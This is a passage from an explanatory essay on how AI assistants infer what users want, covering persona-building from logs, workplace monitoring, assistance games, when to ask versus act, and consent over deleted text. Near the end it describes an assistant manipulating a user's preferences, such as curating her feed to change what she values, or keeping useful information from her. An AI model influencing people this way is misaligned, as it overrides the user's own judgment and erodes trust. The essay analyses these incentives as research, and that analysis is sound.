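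In that test, the system used 70% of each person's sessions to predict which product categories they would shop for in the rest. At least one of its top three guesses was right for all 27 people. Guessing the three most popular categories for everyone got at least one right for 24 of them.

A single portrait may also blend parts of a person's life that are better kept apart. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives each user several personas instead. On a large Korean-language online service, the system condensed an average of 291 searches and clicks over two weeks into 84 short summaries of what the person was trying to do, then grouped these into about five personas. Each persona lists the summaries that support it. Mara might have one as a manager, one as a keen cook and one as a possible teacher, so that opening a budget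 wouldn't lead her assistant to recommend recipes.

Choi and colleagues trained their model to form coherent groups and to avoid claims that went beyond the evidence. Before training, it described one user as a "practical homemaker and household manager"; afterwards, it described them as a household shopper who often uses Costco, a narrower claim with better support. The personas also helped predict which documents people would open the following week. When the system used a persona to rank about 44,000 documents, 74% of the time the top 100 included at least one that the user later opened, compared with 64% for the best general-purpose language models.

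Another language model judged whether the personas were truthful, without input from the users. A persona counted as truthful if the log supported it, even if it was wrong about the user. For example, if Mara had spent two weeks looking up teacher training for her sister, a persona describing her as interested in becoming a teacher could be judged truthful.

### Would people accept any description?

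The evidence that systems can infer deeper motives is mainly that people agree with what the systems wrote about them, but such agreement is easy to obtain. Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test for *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) and later handed each what looked like an individual result. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5, although all had received the same text, which Forer had put together largely from an astrology book. Replications found that people accept such descriptions most readily when they are favourable and seem written for them.

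Participants in the recent studies were told that a system had watched them for days, which makes its conclusions seem very personal. One said reading the lattice's insights was "like looking at a mirror", and another said Tempo's strivings seemed to come "from someone who knew me". *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* acknowledges that several people accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they found them validating.

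The Forer effect doesn't fully explain the ratings. People rejected roughly a fifth of the statements, many of the lattice's insights were unflattering, and some claims, such as that someone works in civil engineering, are either true or false. But the effect is probably strongest for the statements these researchers most want to produce. For example, the lattice inferred that one participant was pursuing many commitments without a single clear focus, which a great many students would say of themselves. Such a statement can be rated highly for depth without giving an assistant any information specific to that person.

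A simple control would be to mix each person's insights with some that the system had produced for other participants, without saying which were which. If Mara rated the insights produced for other people almost as highly as her own, her ratings would be weak evidence that the system had understood her. None of the three studies that relied on people's ratings did this. They also used small samples and watched people for a week or less. Many of the participants came from universities, and the five people who let Shaikh and colleagues' system watch their screens all knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew.

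### Predicting a considered choice

In a stronger test, a system would record, before Mara talks to her manager, the probability that she will turn the post down after hearing the details and thinking for a week. Researchers would keep the prediction from her so that it couldn't influence her, then compare it with her choice. They would repeat this for many decisions by many people, and check whether the system did better than two simple methods: predicting what most people in that position do, and asking the person beforehand what they expect to do.

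It matters that the choice comes after reflection. Chen et al. and Choi et al. tested predictions of later behaviour, but only of further browsing. A system can predict browsing from a person's habits, just as the smart pantry could predict that its owner would finish the Doritos.

The test should also include choices that would differ depending on the person's motive. If Mara wants to refuse because of the hours, an offer with fixed hours should change her mind, but if she dislikes managing people, it shouldn't. A system could predict her refusal but infer the wrong motive, so also predicting her response to the new offer would be better evidence that it understands her. Researchers could check some months later whether people still endorsed their choices. This would still assume that considered choices reveal what people want, but that is easier to defend than assuming that every click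 does.

### When an employer is watching

People may also behave differently because a system is watching. In the Tempo study, one participant worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp. At least one forgot about the recording, which makes the data more natural but means the person is no longer deciding what to share.

These people had volunteered, whereas Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks with a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. The company said that AI agents designed to use computers needed "real examples of how people actually use them", and that it would use the data for nothing else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for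 an exemption. In June it paused the whole programme because sensitive data had become visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). The programme was still suspended in mid-September (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

Meta wanted to teach models how people carry out tasks, which doesn't require knowing what any one employee wants. Other employers use such records to judge individuals. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes thousands of employers who track their workers' location, productivity and communications. One pharmacist's managers counted and timed her appointments, then told her to see patients more quickly. Many of her patients spoke limited English, so she often worked through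 interpreters, but the length of an appointment doesn't show that. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, warns that employers can now compile dossiers to punish workers or try to predict what they will do.

The records may also reach companies that workers don't expect. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers logged 121 instances of nine workplace monitoring products sending workers' data to outside companies, including Meta.

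Shaikh and colleagues recommend that people keep models of themselves on their own computers or on servers they control. The Tempo paper adds that a hierarchy of someone's goals needs as much protection as a password, because it can reveal more than any of the screenshots it was inferred from. If Mara's employer owned the computer and the log, her manager might be able to read the refusal she deleted, or a system's guess about why she deleted it.

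## When should a system ask instead of inferring?

An assistant that has seen Mara's screen but is still unsure what she wants can ask her, or wait until she does something more revealing. Both take time, and people dislike assistants that pester them, so the assistant needs a way to decide when a guess is good enough to act on.

Researchers use assistance games to study when a system should ask instead of inferring. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, determined by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the human act.

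A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might watch someone every morning, infer that they want coffee, and adopt the goal of having coffee itself. In an assistance game, its goal is for the person to have coffee. Its reward depends on what the person actually wants, so a wrong guess lowers that reward even if the robot was confident. It therefore has reason to ask or wait whenever the information is worth more than the delay, without needing a separate rule to do so.

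The human, in turn, has a reason to teach the robot. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, but a robot that saw this would conclude that the human prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, and a robot that interprets the choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50.

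Mara might similarly exaggerate her edits to get a point across. But Milli found that it is safer to assume people aren't teaching, which suggests that a real assistant shouldn't count on such hints.

Until recently, researchers had solved these games only for small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant doesn't know which house the player has in mind. It earns a point for each block it correctly places or removes and loses a point for each mistake. An assistant trained with a standard method learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. AssistanceZero did better by learning to predict the player's actions and the rewards separately and using both predictions to plan.

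With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

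This is good evidence that the approach can work with a huge number of possible goals. But the players knew which house they were building, and the assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it never had to decide whether to ask a question in words. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human knows the reward function and that it never changes, whereas Mara may not know what she wants, and her assistant may change what she wants.

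### Asking Mara or acting for her

Suppose the assistant is 75% sure that Mara doesn't want the post, which is the figure that one reading of her deleted sentence gave. It could write to her manager and decline on her behalf. Declining is worth 1 if she doesn't want the post and −4 if she does. Leaving the matter alone is worth 0. Asking costs 0.1 for the interruption, and the assistant then declines only if she says she doesn't want the post. The expected values are:

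Declining now: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25

Asking first: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.65

Asking is clearly better than declining, and even doing nothing is better. Asking always loses 0.1, but it avoids a loss of 4 whenever the guess would have been wrong. Declining at once is therefore better than asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.1/4, or 2.5%.

The calculation assumes that the 75% is trustworthy, although the confidence scores in Shaikh and colleagues' five-day trial were misleading. It also assumes that somebody has put sensible numbers on an interruption and a lost job. Finally, it assumes that Mara has made up her mind, that the question won't change it and, most importantly, that her answer is correct.

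The calculation also changes if mistakes are easy to undo. If the assistant only drafts a refusal and leaves it for Mara to send, the loss from a wrong guess might be 0.2 instead of 4. Drafting is then worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.70, slightly better than asking. That holds only if she reads the draft before sending it, and the doctors who sent faulty AI drafts to patients evidently didn't always do that.

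*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that uses ordinary language to work out whether a question is worth asking. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, works out what it would do after each one, and estimates how good the results would be. The system asks only if the expected results, allowing for the drawbacks of asking, are better than those of acting straight away.

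This differs from asking whatever would reduce uncertainty most. Learning whether Mara prefers tea to coffee might remove a lot of uncertainty about her without affecting the email. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked noticeably more questions.

The other test involved cooking tasks for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched a system that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

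REVOIR also adapted when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, by asking fewer questions. It needed less clarification overall, while the other methods needed more. GPT-5.4-mini, a general reasoning model, asked very few questions once it had more than a little time to reason. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the time improving its answer rather than considering whether to ask. Assistants may therefore need explicit help deciding whether to ask, even if they reason well about other things.

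The simulated users answered from a written statement of what they wanted, so the main experiments share the assumption that answers are correct. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) provides evidence from real people. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions from an assistant trained to clarify requests and 4.9 from the untrained version. With the trained assistant, they also finished about a minute and a half sooner and got results closer to the target. But for the same number of questions, conversations with the trained assistant were about 190 words longer, so counting questions can understate the work involved.

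### Can Mara give the right answer?

If Mara's answer is sometimes wrong, asking is worth less. Let *a* be the probability that she answers correctly, whichever way the truth lies. Asking is then worth 0.75*a* − 4 × 0.25(1 − *a*) − 0.1, or 1.75*a* − 1.1:

| How often her answer is right | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.475 |
| 80% | 0.30 |
| 60% | −0.05 |

Asking still beats declining without asking in every row. But if her answer is right less than about 63% of the time, the assistant would do better to leave the email alone. When her answers are unreliable, the assistant can also reasonably act on slightly less evidence. If they are right 90% of the time, the confidence it needs to decline without asking falls from 97.5% to about 94.6%.

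*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's explanations. It argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of the paper's studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

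In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent, with Tide as the expected answer. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "I like the Tide box". Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would.

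They acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review of earlier research as selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that a pair of stockings might look brighter because of its position, so a shopper who chose it for its brightness would be right about her reason even though the pair was no brighter than the others.

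Even if the original argument is correct, it mainly concerns why people do things. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson thought people know their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans" better than observers do. Mara may therefore be a good source on whether she wants the post but a poor one on why. An assistant that needs to know whether the hours are the problem could ask if she would take the post with fixed hours, instead of asking for her reasons. To answer, she would still have to imagine the job accurately.

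More recent evidence suggests that people know more about how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size or quality of plot, and then report how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and those that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Experts on decision-making had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

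About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, so their weights were easy to report. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants.

Another group saw all of someone else's choices and earned more money the better they identified that person's weights. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an onlooker can't easily see. However, a statistical model derived the "correct" weights from those same choices, so a program with 100 tidy choices and the right model would have had little need to ask. Asking helps more when the record is short and messy, as Mara's is.

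Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and how insightful people thought they were didn't predict it, so an assistant can't judge Mara's reliability by how sure she sounds. The participants also knew in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported on choices they had just made, whereas Mara would be reporting on a job she has never done. The assistant should let her say she hasn't decided, an answer the calculation leaves out, and then wait until after Monday's conversation.

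### What people leave out of their requests

Even people who know what they want don't always say it. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied students who built websites by describing them to an AI system. Some recorded their screens and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers compared each prompt with what the student had said in the four minutes before sending it. Of 38 intentions they voiced, 27 (71%) appeared in the prompt. One student said aloud not to use any AI-generated images but left that out of the prompt, and another omitted a requirement that images load immediately.

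The 38 intentions came from only eight prompts by six people, and an AI model did the first round of coding. Boussioux and colleagues offer the percentage as an illustration, not an estimate for people in general. Thinking aloud also misses some of what a person intends. About 39% of what the students typed was something they hadn't said beforehand, though much of this was pasted text. Still, an assistant that treats a prompt as a complete statement of someone's wishes will sometimes miss a firm requirement.

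People may also be stating their requests less explicitly than they used to. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that implied the task without naming it rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. For example, someone might paste in an essay and write "below is my essay", expecting the system to edit it.

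Part of the rise comes from later replies in a conversation, such as "Try again", which rely on what came before, but the share also rose among opening prompts, from 32.4% to 44.6%. Users had chosen to share all the conversations publicly, and the people using ChatGPT changed over those two years, so the figures don't show that any individual became less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned that the system can work out what they mean.

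A system can often infer what a person wants without asking. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that people rated a model's responses as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt made the user's implied intention explicit. Someone who writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" is probably asking for guidance, and asking whether they want help would be tiresome.

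An implied request therefore isn't in itself a reason to ask. If Mara pasted in her manager's offer with no instruction, the assistant could safely infer that she wants help with a reply, but not which reply she wants. Wrongly assuming she wants help would waste a few seconds, while guessing the wrong reply could lose her a job.

### When the system changes the answer

An assistant can also make its guess about Mara come true by influencing her. It gains nothing by doing this in an assistance game with a fixed reward function. If her preferences can change, whether it gains depends on which version of them it is meant to satisfy.

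The reward function from earlier gives 5 to Mara's present post and 3 to the new one. An assistant that chooses what she reads could leave her alone, and she would stay in her present post and rate the result 5. Or it could fill her feed for a month with stories about successful managers. She might then come to value the new post at 8, accept it, and report that she is delighted. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction would choose the second course, although she now values the new post at only 3.

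Scoring the assistant by her present values would remove that incentive but create another. Suppose a friend who manages a team is about to tell her what the work is really like, and the conversation would lead to the same change, from 3 to 8. By her present values, she would be better off missing the conversation, so the assistant would have a reason to keep her from learning something she might be very glad to know.

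Requiring both her present and future selves to approve would rule out the month of stories, but it would also stop the assistant from putting her in touch with the friend. The numbers are the same in both cases. A reward function covering only the two jobs doesn't record that one change comes from one-sided material someone else selected and the other from relevant information.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. They also compare eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change, and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Their analysis is theoretical, but the experiment in which X's algorithmic feed shifted users'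 political opinions suggests the concern is realistic.

A question can influence people too. "Shall I politely decline?" suggests an answer, and Mara may agree just because it is late. "Do you want to accept, decline or talk first?" is more neutral, although the order of the options may still matter. The assistant could also record what she said before it made any suggestions, so that it can tell whether she has changed her mind since. The assistant should not earn a better score merely because she agrees with it.

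### May a system learn from deleted text?

The 75% came from a sentence that Mara deleted instead of sending. There is a strong argument that deleting it withdrew any consent to its use, since people ordinarily delete a sentence because they have decided not to say it. Someone who tears up a letter hasn't invited anyone to reassemble it. Mara may have agreed to let the assistant read her emails without imagining that this included every phrase she tried and rejected.

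People also need somewhere to try out thoughts they don't hold, and Mara may no longer feel free to do that on her computer. Others could hold the sentence against her, since many of the people Minaei and colleagues surveyed saw deletion as a bad sign.

On the other hand, Mara hid the sentence from her manager, but she may not have meant to hide it from her assistant. Word processors already keep deleted text for a while so that people can undo mistakes. If the assistant ignored the sentence, it might congratulate her on the promotion and draft an eager acceptance. A human secretary who had watched her write the refusal would know better, and Mara would probably be grateful for their tact.

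Deletions are hard to interpret, though, which weakens the case for learning from them. Asking places little burden on her and lets her control what she reveals, but the question shouldn't expose the log. If the assistant says "I saw you write that you'd rather not take the post", she may feel watched, which could raise the burden far above 0.1. If the burden were 1, asking would be worth −0.25, no better than declining without asking and worse than doing nothing.

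The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It has no special rule for deleted drafts, but a deleted sentence stored under Mara's account would be covered, and an inference drawn from it probably would be too. A company needs a legal basis to process such data. If it relies on consent, the consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but Mara can then ask the company to erase the data if it has no other legal basis for keeping them.

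Pressing delete probably doesn't legally withdraw Mara's consent, because consent applies to a use of data, not to a particular sentence. The company may also rely on a legal basis other than consent, such as its legitimate interests, though Mara can then object. Whatever the basis, the company must collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and it can't freely reuse that data for an incompatible one. So if it keeps deleted text to let Mara undo a mistake, it can't automatically use that text to build a profile of her ambitions. Consent is an especially weak basis if the assistant belongs to her employer, because she may not feel free to refuse.

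The law thus allows practices that Mara might reasonably resent. A more considerate assistant would keep deleted text on her own computer, only for as long as she might want to undo the deletion, and wouldn't learn from it unless she had separately agreed. If she agreed, she should be able to see and remove what it inferred, much as Tempo's users could edit their strivings. She should also be able to turn learning off before writing something difficult, without explaining why.
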